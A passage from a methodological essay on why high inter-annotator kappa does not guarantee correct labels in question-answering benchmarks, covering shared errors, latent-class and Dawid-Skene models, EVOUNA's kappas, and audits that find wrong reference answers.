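where q is the average of a and Var(a) its variance. Only the first term reflects average accuracy, and the second raises kappa whenever difficulty varies. If annotators have a 99% chance of being right on half the answers and an 80% chance on the rest, the correction is small. Their true accuracy is 89.5%, and the simple formula would put it at 90.6%. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found something similar in simulations of medical tests, where ignoring a patient characteristic that influenced both tests generally caused little bias, even when its influence was moderate.

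The bias becomes large when some answers mislead most people. Suppose each annotator has a 97% chance of being right on 80% of the answers but only a 10% chance on the other 20%, perhaps because of a popular misconception. Kappa is then 0.83, which the simple formula converts to 95.7% accuracy, although the true figure is 79.6%. Question sets about general knowledge probably contain some such answers, but their number cannot be determined from two annotators' labels.

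### What adjudication leaves untouched

Suppose the person who adjudicates the disagreements never makes a mistake. For the pair with independent errors, adjudication corrects the 100 disputed labels and leaves three wrong labels in 1,000, so the final labels are 99.7% accurate. For the pair with shared errors, adjudication also corrects the 100 disputed labels, but the final labels are only 80% accurate. The other 200 wrong labels remain because A and B agreed on them, so the adjudicator never saw them.

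Adjudication improves on a single annotator's labels by at most the rate of disagreement, and on average by half that rate, which is five percentage points here. When agreement is high, adjudication can therefore correct only the few errors that show up as disagreements. Readers of a paper that reports a high kappa and adjudicated disagreements still need a reason to think that the agreed labels are right.

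Sending the adjudicator a random sample of the *agreed* answers would supply one. Of the 900 answers on which the pair with shared errors agree, 22% have wrong labels, so a check of 100 should find about 22. For the other pair, a check of 100 would most likely find none. If a check of 60 agreed answers finds no wrong labels, the error rate among agreed answers is probably below 5%. If a check of 300 finds none, the rate is probably below about 1%. The adjudicator has to consult the facts, because someone who works from the same false reference answers will confirm the same errors.

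### Five unknowns and three numbers

The ambiguity in the table is what statisticians call a failure of identification, in which different explanations predict exactly the same data. A larger sample does not resolve it, because it only gives more precise estimates of the same four cells.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, show by counting that two annotators' labels alone cannot determine their error rates. Yes-or-no labels from two annotators fill four cells, but only three of the counts are free because all four must add up to the number of answers. The five unknowns are the true share of correct answers and, for each annotator, the rate of accepting incorrect answers and the rate of rejecting correct ones. If the annotators' errors are not independent, there are two more unknowns, one for the correct answers and one for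 the incorrect ones.

The formula (2q − 1)² makes up for the shortage by assuming that all four error rates are equal and that half the answers are correct. Researchers can make weaker assumptions, but they have to make some unless they collect more data.

A third annotator makes it possible to estimate each annotator's accuracy by comparing agreement between pairs. Three annotators' labels fill eight cells, which give seven free numbers. If errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns: the share of answers that are correct and two error rates for each annotator. When half the answers are correct and each annotator is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the kappa between A and B is (2q_A − 1)(2q_B − 1), where q_A and q_B are their accuracies. If A and B are 80% accurate and C is 97% accurate, the kappa is 0.36 between A and B and 0.56 between C and either of them.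 Under these assumptions, one can recover all three accuracies from the three kappas.

Walter and Irwig apply the general version to three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Readers 1 and 3 agreed on 96% of the men, with a kappa of 0.59. The model estimates that each of them missed about a quarter of the true cases (23.5% and 25.1%). Treating the majority opinion as the truth gives much lower miss rates (14.5% and 15.8%), partly because it counts a true case as healthy when two readers miss it. The model also estimates that reader 2 was the least accurate of the three. But Walter and Irwig note that correlated errors between readers 1 and 3 would also fit the data, and three annotators don't provide enough data to check for them.

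Four annotators provide 15 free numbers for nine unknowns, so researchers can test whether the independence model fits. Walter and Irwig warn that the test may have little power. It also cannot detect errors in the reference answers that all four annotators use. If the annotators apply the same false references and make unrelated slips, their labels will fit the model perfectly, but its hidden category will be "agrees with the reference" rather than "correct".

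Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two observers are enough to estimate both observers' error rates if they examine two groups with different prevalences. The method assumes that each observer's error rates are the same in both groups and that the observers' errors are independent. That leaves six unknowns, two prevalences and four error rates, and the two groups' tables of results provide six free numbers. Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

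That match is impressive, but it checks only missed cases, not false alarms. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests. When two tests tend to err on the same people, the method generally underestimates their error rates, according to work by Vacek that Walter and Irwig describe.

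For question answering, the second sample could be a weaker system's answers. The assumption that annotators have the same error rates on both samples would then be doubtful, because they may miss a strong system's plausible mistakes more often than a weak system's obvious ones.

The method also has two solutions that fit the data equally well. Annotators who are wrong 5% of the time produce the same tables as annotators who are wrong 95% of the time when the true label of every answer is reversed. Researchers have to rule out the second solution by assuming that the annotators do better than chance. This assumption is usually safe, but it doesn't rule out shared errors. The annotators who were both wrong on 20% of answers still meet it, because they are 75% accurate.

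If researchers know from another source whether some answers are correct, they can count each annotator's errors on those answers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that they can then correct a system's score without assuming that the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose an annotator accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, and labels 78% of a system's answers as correct. The system's true score is (0.78 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 80%. This correction requires the annotator's error rates to be the same on the other answers as on the known ones, and it does not show which individual labels are wrong.

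The answers treated as known must be correct. Hui and Walter cite a study that tested computer diagnosis against a physician's opinion and assumed the physician was right, which made the computer appear to make more errors than it did.

### The Dawid and Skene model

The best-known method for estimating accuracy from several people's labels comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). Dawid and Skene designed it to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true entries. In one application, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

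The model gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true category, and assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current guesses as true, and estimate the prevalence and each annotator's error rates from them.
2. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and make these probabilities the new guesses.

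The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

The second step gives more weight to more accurate annotators. Suppose A and B, who are each 80% accurate, accept an answer that C, who is 97% accurate, rejects. If half of all answers are correct, the odds that this one is correct start at 1. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.20 = 4, and C's rejection multiplies them by 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. The final odds are about 0.49, a probability of 33%, so the model classifies the answer as incorrect even though two of the three annotators accepted it.

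This can help a good deal when the assumptions are right. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the model with majority voting on three labels per item from simulated annotators. With five expert and seven mediocre annotators in the pool, the model recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 85.4%. When annotators' error rates depended on the true category, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%. Neither test covered errors that annotators share.

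Shared errors can make the model rank annotators in the wrong order. Suppose A and B are the pair from the earlier table, each 75% accurate with a kappa of 0.80, and a third annotator, C, is 95% accurate and makes errors unrelated to theirs. C's kappa with each of them is 0.45. Because the model treats all annotators' errors as unrelated, it attributes the close agreement between A and B to accuracy. It estimates their accuracy at 94.7% and C's at 75%, which fits the data perfectly but ranks the best annotator last. The model's final labels follow A and B where they agree and C where they don't, so they are 79.5% accurate, compared with 95% for C's labels alone.

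Walter and Irwig describe this danger for clinicians, who are likely to misclassify the same patients if they have had similar training. A colleague who does not share their errors may then look less skilled. Knowing each annotator's error rates does not fully solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three language models as annotators, two of which share training data and prompts. A method that assumes independence chooses the wrong label even with the correct error rates for all three, because it counts the two similar models' matching labels as separate evidence.

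Researchers sometimes apply the model to only two annotators, whose labels leave too many unknowns to determine the error rates, even if their errors are independent. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine the labels of two language models. The calculation started from 400 human labels and included prior assumptions that favoured accurate annotators, so the estimates must depend heavily on the human labels and those assumptions.

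### Labelling as measurement

Recent work tries to describe where labelling errors come from before estimating how many there are. Chew and colleagues divide them into three kinds: errors that arise from the item, which tend to affect everyone who labels it; errors that reflect an annotator's lasting habits or knowledge; and momentary lapses. For tasks such as judging offensiveness, they also allow that annotators may hold different views of the right label.

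Of these sources of error, lapses and personal habits mostly cause disagreements, which lower kappa, while errors that arise from the item can raise it. Chew and colleagues illustrate item errors with the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. Two hypothetical annotators both wrongly label it "unverifiable" and do so again on a second attempt, so they agree perfectly with each other and with their own earlier labels.

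They tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. The odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs. But their main analysis defined an error as a label that differed from the annotators' consensus, and they also measured ambiguity from the annotators' labels. If all four annotators made the same mistake, their labels would all count as correct. The study is therefore better evidence about why annotators disagree than about how often they make the same mistake.

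Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish bad labels caused by annotators not following instructions from those caused by instructions that don't settle which label is right, because retraining annotators doesn't fix the instructions. EVOUNA's instructions may not have settled the right label for the greasers question. Low agreement would reveal this problem only if annotators chose different labels.

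Harvey and colleagues also recommend having the same person label some items again later. They cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology in which only 56 reported such a check. Relabeling can catch lapses, but someone who holds a false belief will probably give the same wrong label both times. Their advice to define the concept explicitly is a more direct way to address errors that annotators share. For correctness labels, that means deciding in advance whether the reference answer or the facts should prevail when they conflict.

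Several of the researchers interviewed already knew that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels. Most of those who had managed annotation projects still calculated agreement and tried to make it high, because they felt that others would not accept their labels as valid without it.

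## Agreement reported in studies that grade answers by hand

Published kappas for correctness labels range from about 0.7 to 1.00. The details of the studies suggest that the questions, and whether annotators could see a reference answer, matter at least as much to high agreement as careful annotators and clear guidelines.

### How EVOUNA's annotators worked

Wang and colleagues began with 3,610 Natural Questions and 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They dropped questions whose answers change over time, such as "Who is the current US president?", and questions whose reference answers had severe faults. The filter removed 590 of the Natural Questions (16%) and 62 of the TriviaQA questions (3%). Five systems then answered every remaining question, and a refusal counted as an answer.

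The researchers did the labelling themselves and divided it by system. One annotator took FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, another took GPT-4, and another took Bing Chat. Their guidelines settle several points on which sensible people might differ:

- An answer that gives one name when the question asks for four is incorrect.
- A misspelled answer is incorrect.
- "1840s" is good enough for when people first used the term "social justice". If a question needs an exact date, the day, month and year must all be right.
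- "Canada" is good enough for where "Oak Island" was filmed. If a question needs a state, city or county, each must be right.
- When an explanation follows a direct answer, only the direct answer counts.

Rules like these make it easier for two annotators to agree, but don't always make their labels more accurate. Both annotators should reject a misspelled name that any reader would recognise, and both should accept a correct name followed by a false explanation. The rules for dates and places also leave annotators to decide how much detail a question needs. In *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, Yao and Barbosa (2024) use the Oak Island question as an example of ambiguity. The only reference answer is "Oak Island", but they argue that "Nova Scotia, Canada" could also be acceptable.

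Wang and colleagues kept some false reference answers, including "federal republic" for the question "what is the democracy of the united states?" They acknowledge that their dataset may spread misinformation as a result. In 2026 other researchers re-labelled a sample of the answers for factual correctness, which is a different test from having a second person apply the same guidelines.

### EVOUNA's kappas

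To measure agreement, a second annotator labelled 500 answers from each system on each question collection.

| System | Agreement, Natural Questions | κ, Natural Questions | κ, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 96.3% | 0.911 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.8% | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| ChatGPT | 95.6% | 0.904 | 0.966 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 0.888 | 0.991 |
| Bing Chat | 95.5% | 0.864 | 0.992 |

Wang and colleagues multiply the kappas by 100, note that all are above 80, and conclude that there is "strong alignment and agreement among our annotations". This is fair as a claim about agreement, because even the lowest kappa, 0.864 for Bing Chat, has a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.92 based on the simple standard error.

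The published figures are also consistent with each other. The annotators gave the same label to 95.5% of Bing Chat's answers to the Natural Questions, and people accepted about 80% of those answers. This makes chance agreement 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68 and kappa (0.955 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.86.

The TriviaQA kappas imply 11 disagreements in 2,500 answers, compared with about 96 in 2,500 for the Natural Questions. The 11 comprise three for GPT-3.5, six for ChatGPT, one each for GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and none for FiD. The 95.5% agreement that Yao and Barbosa reprint for Bing Chat on TriviaQA must be a misprint, because it allows a kappa of at most about 0.91, not the reported 0.992.

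Graders using the same guidelines therefore had nearly nine times as many disagreements on one collection as on the other. Much of the difference is probably because quiz setters usually try to write questions with a single answer, while people typing into Google do not. The filter also removed a far larger share of the Natural Questions, which is consistent with this explanation.

Wang and colleagues also present the agreement figures as the accuracy of "Another Human", in the same table as their automatic graders. They attribute the high scores to people's innate ability to judge answers. But this accuracy is measured against the first annotator's labels, so it is the same quantity as observed agreement.

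The paper's precision and recall figures show that the second annotator was stricter on Bing Chat's answers to the Natural Questions, rejecting 4.2% of the answers the first had accepted. The first had rejected only 1.3% of the answers the second accepted. The second annotator was therefore the stricter one in about three quarters of the disagreements, and the system's score would be about 2.4 points lower by that annotator's labels. This difference is larger than the 1.1-point gap between Bing Chat (79.9%) and GPT-4 (78.8%) in the full results. Different people labelled those two systems, so a difference in strictness could account for the whole gap.

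### Annotators who saw no reference answer

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues drew 301 questions from the same pool of 3,610 Natural Questions and collected answers from twelve systems, which left 1,490 different answers after they merged duplicates. Two annotators saw only the question and an answer, without the reference answer or the name of the system. They could use a search engine to find evidence.

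The annotators disagreed on 202 answers, or 13.6%, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.728. EVOUNA's annotators disagreed on only 3.2% to 4.5% of answers to questions from this pool.

Comparing the kappas understates this gap. Agreement of 86.4% and a kappa of 0.728 imply that Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators accepted about half of the answers, the share at which a given agreement rate yields the highest kappa. The share was probably this low because different systems often gave the same correct answer, and these duplicates were merged, while wrong answers varied. If EVOUNA's annotators had disagreed on 13.6% of Bing Chat's answers, their kappa would have been only about 0.58, because about 80% of Bing Chat's answers were correct.

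Most of the disagreements came from questions with somewhat subjective answers. Some were ambiguous ("what is the corporate tax rate in great britain"), some asked for a list ("who dies in the lost city of z"), and some depended on the date ("latest series of keeping up with the kardashians"). EVOUNA's filter removes questions that depend on the date. A reference answer would have helped with the others, because both annotators would have known which tax rate or characters to look for.

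Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the procedure on CuratedTREC, a collection of older questions whose makers had removed ambiguous and outdated ones. This time the annotators disagreed on 150 of 1,872 answers (8.0%), and kappa was 0.835. They again worked without reference answers, so the change of questions is the most likely reason for the higher agreement. But the collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ambiguity.

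Annotators who work without reference answers can catch errors in those answers. For the question "what is the largest ethnic group in Mexico today?", the reference answer is "K'iche", while Kamalloo and colleagues give the correct answer as "Mestizos". Their annotators could accept "Mestizos", but they had to find the evidence themselves, which gave them more chances to disagree. Of the 493 answers that the annotators accepted and exact match rejected, 14% involved an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer.

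### Checking the facts with a reference in view

Comparing these two studies suggests that a narrower rule produces a higher kappa because it leaves annotators less to decide. If this were the main influence on kappa, annotators who check facts would always agree less than those who compare answers with references.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide a counterexample to this in *TrustScore*. Two annotators labelled three language models' answers to 1,000 questions from five collections as correct or incorrect. They saw the reference answers, but because a pilot had found a number of these to be wrong, the researchers told them to treat the references as a guide and verify answers through their own internet searches. Even under this broad, fact-based rule, kappa was 0.89, within the range of EVOUNA's figures for the Natural Questions.

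The evidence is thin because only fifty examples received two labels. Zheng and colleagues report kappas of 0.88, 0.82 and 0.92 for the three models. If the examples were fifty answers split among the three models, each model would have only 16 or 17, and a kappa of 0.92 would be impossible because a single disagreement would bring it below 0.89. The examples must therefore have been fifty questions with three answers each. With 150 answers, about half of them correct, the 95% interval for the overall kappa is roughly 0.82 to 0.96. It should be somewhat wider, since three answers to the same question are not independent.

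The questions may also have been unusually easy to grade. Zheng and colleagues excluded yes-or-no questions, comparisons, and any question that one of the models had failed to answer properly, so annotators seldom had to decide how to grade a refusal or an evasive reply.

The visible reference most plausibly explains much of the agreement. When it was right, as it presumably was for most questions, both annotators started with the same answer and only had to confirm it. Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators had to find an answer first and could end up with different ones. If this explanation is right, a shared starting point raises agreement, and annotators can have one even under a broad rule.

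### The same rule on different questions

If agreement depended mostly on the grading rule, annotators following one rule should also reach similar kappas on different questions. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024), three graduate students labeled three language models' answers to 100 questions from each of three collections. The students saw the reference answers and judged whether each response aligned with them and was relevant.

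Fleiss' kappa was 0.85 to 0.97 on TriviaQA and 0.91 to 0.96 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. It was lower, 0.74 to 0.81, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The same students applied the same rule to all three collections. The lowest TruthfulQA figure is close to the agreement that Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators reached without references. Language-model graders had similar difficulties on TruthfulQA, which Badshah and Sajjad attribute to the deeper understanding it requires and to the more concise answers in the other two collections.

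Ambiguity can also lower agreement, even when the grading rule is very narrow. The annotators in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) had to accept any response containing a reference answer, with few exceptions. Their kappa was 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA.

None of these studies had people label the same answers under two different rules, which would be the direct test. The closest experiment used a language model as the grader. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) asked human annotators only whether the response contained the meaning of the reference answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4's kappa with these human labels was 0.627, lower than that of smaller models. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was using too much background knowledge, so they told it not to worry about real-world factuality and to treat the task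 as "soft matching". With these instructions and some smaller changes, its kappa rose to 0.725.

GPT-4 and the annotators had been grading by slightly different criteria, and agreement improved when the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the criteria more similar. This fits the idea that graders agree when they share a rule, whether or not the rule correctly identifies right answers. But GPT-3.5's kappa fell from 0.729 to 0.509 under the rewritten instructions, so the effect depends heavily on the grader. People might also respond differently from either model.

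### Human agreement as a standard for LLM judges

Some researchers use the kappa between human annotators as the target for an automatic grader. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three annotators scored 1,994 answers by comparing them with reference answers. The annotators had professional experience of this kind of work and had to pass a pilot phase of 350 tasks with at least 80% accuracy. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.801.

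Narrow rules alone do not explain the level of agreement here either. Trained annotators compared answers with references they could see, but still agreed less than Zheng and colleagues' fact-checkers. One reason may be that an answer could score 0, 0.5 or 1, so annotators could disagree over partial credit as well as over whether an answer was wrong. The material was also harder, since it included technical support questions and corporate documents.

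Han and colleagues then tested 54 language models as judges. After excluding those whose scores correlated poorly with human scores, they placed each remaining model in a group with the three annotators. They called a model "human-like" if its average kappa was within one standard deviation of the annotators' average. Twenty-three models qualified, with kappas from 0.753 to 0.806.

All but one of the human-like models fell below 0.801, so it is a less strict threshold than it appears. Han and colleagues recalculate the human average for each model's group, and a model with a kappa of 0.780 almost exactly matched the average for its group. The standard deviation is also unreliable, because it comes from only three pairs of people.

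Four more models agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators typically agreed with one another. Han and colleagues call them "super-consistent" and offer two explanations. These models may identify the right answer more reliably than any one person, or they may miss subtleties over which people reasonably disagree. The researchers say they cannot tell from their benchmark which explanation is right, and suggest testing the models on synthetic data where the truth is known.

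Other researchers treat human agreement as a ceiling. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, describes the kappa of 0.820 between its two human reviewers as the practical ceiling for its grading method. Yao and Barbosa similarly treat the second annotator's scores in EVOUNA as upper bounds set by ambiguity and inconsistency. These figures are good reason not to expect an automatic grader to match the labels perfectly, but the four super-consistent models show that they are not strict limits.

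### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table lists the studies that give enough detail to compare. Badshah and Sajjad report how often all three annotators agreed, so the table shows their figure converted to disagreement between pairs.

| Study | Questions | What annotators used | Answers | Disagreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Natural Questions | Reference | 5 × 500 | 3.2–4.5% | 0.86–0.92 |
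| Wang and colleagues | TriviaQA | Reference | 5 × 500 | 0–1.2% | 0.97–1.00 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | Natural Questions | Web search | 1,490 | 13.6% | 0.73 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | CuratedTREC | Web search | 1,872 | 8.0% | 0.84 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Five collections | Reference and web search | 50 examples | – | 0.89 |
| Badshah and Sajjad | TruthfulQA | Reference | 3 × 100 | 9–12% | 0.74–0.81 |
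| Badshah and Sajjad | TriviaQA | Reference | 3 × 100 | 1–5% | 0.85–0.97 |
| Badshah and Sajjad | HotpotQA | Reference | 3 × 100 | 1–3% | 0.91–0.96 |
| Han and colleagues | Six collections | Reference, three-level scale | 1,994 | – | 0.80 |

Even within EVOUNA, kappa and observed agreement rank the systems differently. The annotators agreed more often on GPT-4's answers to the Natural Questions (96.6%) than on FiD's (96.3%), but kappa was lower for GPT-4 (0.888 against 0.911) because more of its answers were correct. The last column is therefore not a reliable ranking of how careful the annotators were.

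Badshah and Sajjad's results give an even clearer example. In three of their nine samples, the students were unanimous on 99 of 100 answers, but kappa fell from 0.97 to 0.96 to 0.92 as the share of correct answers rose from 88% to 91% to 96%.

Judgments with the same percent agreement can have very different kappas. In *MARCH* (2025), a study of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, five annotators averaged 97.8% agreement both on whether answers were informative and on whether questions were ambiguous. Fleiss' kappa was 0.907 for informativeness and 0.589 for ambiguity.

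Percentages are not always comparable either, because researchers count agreement differently. *SAGE* (2025), a study of a judge that searches the web, reports 98.3% agreement and Fleiss' kappas of up to 0.978 for human labels on AmbigQA and HotpotQA. If 98.3% were agreement between pairs of annotators, kappa could not exceed 0.966. The percentage probably counts answers on which every annotator agreed, which for three annotators would mean about 98.9% agreement between pairs. If so, it measures a different quantity from EVOUNA's percentages.

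The studies also differ in what people judged. The reviewers for *BLUEX v2* judged 200 individual grading criteria rather than whole answers, and agreed on 94.5% of them. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators judged answers to questions about images, and reached 98.1% agreement and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 on 540 items. Exam criteria, answers about images and replies to Google queries give annotators different opportunities to disagree, and correcting for chance agreement does not remove that difference.

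Small samples add further uncertainty. The five annotators in *MARCH* agreed perfectly about correctness, but on only 60 instances. Even if they would disagree on one instance in twenty, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of containing no disagreements. They had also discussed ambiguous cases in calibration sessions, so their labels were not fully independent if any of those cases were among the 60. Zheng and colleagues' interval of 0.82 to 0.96 covers all five of EVOUNA's kappas for the Natural Questions, so these figures don't establish which pair of annotators was more consistent.

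Most of these figures also come from only two or three people. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) has four labels for each of 450 answers, which allows a separate kappa for every pair of annotators. To compare two labelling rules properly, researchers would need to have several annotators apply both rules to the same answers and publish the full table of labels for each pair of annotators.

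## Agreed labels checked against the facts

In 2026, Feng and colleagues came close to testing two labelling rules on the same answers. They took answers that EVOUNA had already labelled against reference answers and had new annotators judge them against the facts. The new labels differed from the old ones far more often than EVOUNA's own annotators had disagreed with each other.

### A second set of labels for EVOUNA

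The researchers drew 998 answers, each to a different question. For each of the five systems on each of the two question collections, they took 50 answers labelled correct in EVOUNA and 50 labelled incorrect, except that one group had only 48. They excluded every question they had used to develop their own grader, FactForm. FactForm is a language model that accepts answers matching a reference and checks the rest against Wikipedia passages.

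Two annotators independently labelled 400 of the 998 answers. They worked without the reference answers, recorded a source for each label, and were told not to use language models. An answer that lacked a required part counted as incorrect.

The two annotators disagreed on 44 answers (11%), and kappa was 0.74. A third person, who saw both labels and the reasons for them, sided with the first annotator 26 times, with the second 15 times, and with neither three times. The final labels were 272 correct, 112 incorrect and 16 neither. After weighting, about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, and about 4% of those labelled correct were factually incorrect.

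One rejected answer named Columbus as the largest city in Ohio. The reference answers list Cleveland, which used to be the largest. The filtering for EVOUNA was meant to remove questions whose answers change over time, but it missed this one. Another question asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference answer is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the new annotators accepted "Melbourne".

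The Ohio reference is out of date, but the Moonee Ponds reference is right, and a stricter fact-checker could have rejected "Melbourne" as too imprecise. The 30% therefore includes some answers that are correct only by a fairly generous standard, and Feng and colleagues do not say how many.

The new labels are also fallible. The annotators were unpaid colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers, and they reported spending averages of about 100 and 60 seconds per answer. That is enough time to look up the largest city in Ohio, but not much for an obscure or ambiguous question. Someone who looks for support for a proposed answer may also accept it too easily, which would make the 30% too high.

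### Weighting the hard cases

Feng and colleagues chose only some of the 400 answers at random. They labelled all 167 answers on which FactForm clearly disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges that saw only the references, and drew the other 233 at random from the remaining 831. They had time to label only that many, and their main aim was to compare graders. An answer that every grader scores the same way does not help to show which grader is better, so they gave priority to answers on which graders disagreed.

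As a result, disputed answers make up 17% of the full sample but 42% of the labelled one. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. All disputed answers were certain to be selected, so each counts once. Each randomly drawn answer counts about 3.6 times (831/233).

Of the 384 answers that ended up as correct or incorrect, 197 were labelled incorrect in EVOUNA and 187 correct. The new annotators judged 272 of the 384 correct. Even if these include all 187 answers labelled correct in EVOUNA, the other 85 must come from the 197 labelled incorrect, so at least 43% of those 197 were factually correct. Weighting reduces this figure to 30%.

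*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity question sets, flagged questions on which at least half of the language models tested chose the same supposedly wrong answer. A model with access to search then found that the stored answer was wrong for 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked. The paper warns against a similar misreading of this figure, which is not the error rate for the question sets as a whole because the flagged questions were the suspicious ones.

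Weighting removes the bias in Feng and colleagues' percentages but not the sampling error. Each answer has a weight of at least one, so the 4% figure, which represents 23.1 weighted answers, comes from at most 23 labelled answers. The percentages also describe a sample with equal numbers of answers from each system and collection, and individual systems could differ considerably.

Over-sampling hard cases also lowers kappa. It was 0.85 on the 233 random answers and 0.50 on the 167 disputed ones. The random answers represent 83% of the full sample, so kappa would probably have been around 0.8 if all 400 answers had been drawn at random.

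Even that figure would not be comparable with EVOUNA's kappas of 0.86 to 1.00. Half of the sampled answers were labeled "incorrect" in EVOUNA, compared with about a fifth of Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions, and a more even split between correct and incorrect answers raises kappa for a given amount of disagreement. The new annotators also had separate labels for refusals and undeterminable answers, and had to find the facts themselves.

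### Many wrong labels and a nearly correct score

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and annotators following EVOUNA's rules label 800 of them correct. If Feng and colleagues' two rates apply, the labels compare with the facts as follows.

| | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factually correct** | 765 | 60 | 825 |
| **Factually incorrect** | 35 | 140 | 175 |
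| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

About 95 labels, or nearly 10%, are factually wrong. Of these, 60 reject correct answers and 35 accept incorrect ones. These errors partly cancel out, so the system's measured accuracy is 80%, close to its factual accuracy of about 83%.

Two annotators would probably share most of these errors. In EVOUNA's agreement checks, the second annotator disagreed with the first on at most 4.5% of any system's answers, or 45 in 1,000. Even if the first annotator had been wrong in every disagreement, the two would still have agreed on at least 50 of the 95 wrong labels. Kappa between the reference-based labels and the facts in the table is about 0.69, well below the kappas between EVOUNA's annotators.

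If the labels have the same error rates for every system, a difference in measured accuracy between two systems is about one and a half times the difference in factual accuracy. GPT-4's lead over FiD on Natural Questions would then shrink from 9.9 points to about 6.5. But the error rates probably differ, because a system that searches the web, such as Bing Chat, is more likely than an older system to give a correct answer that is newer than the reference.

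The wrong labels matter much more when researchers use them to test automatic graders. A grader that was right about every fact would accept 60 of the 200 answers labelled incorrect, so it would appear to accept 30% of wrong answers. It would agree with about 90% of the labels overall. The LLM judge in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* agreed with 95.1% of EVOUNA's labels, so it would look better than this factually perfect grader.

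LLM judges given only the reference answers reach high agreement with the labels partly by repeating their errors. The data Feng and colleagues used to develop FactForm included 26 answers that were labelled incorrect in EVOUNA but that their annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges given retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

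### Wrong reference answers in other benchmarks

Audits of other question sets also find wrong reference answers, at rates that vary widely with the questions.

TriviaQA is one of the two datasets EVOUNA draws on. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one of the researchers checked 100 of its reference answers against online sources and found 97 correct. For five questions, the references left out other acceptable answers. Half of the 100 questions came from a special subset of the data and had no wrong references. Of the other 50, 25 had been graded as answered correctly and 25 as answered incorrectly. All three wrong references were among the 25 graded as answered incorrectly, an error rate of 12% for that group.

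Feng and colleagues found the same imbalance in EVOUNA. When a reference is wrong, a system that gives the true answer doesn't match it and is marked incorrect. A system is wrongly marked correct only if it makes the same mistake as the reference, which is much less likely. Even a small share of wrong references can therefore account for a substantial share of the answers labelled incorrect.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions meant to be difficult. Two different people had supplied a source for each question. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) first removed duplicates and rebalanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then used language models with web search to look for conflicts between sources, and reviewed the conflicts by hand. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer according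 to the sources, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the stored answer.

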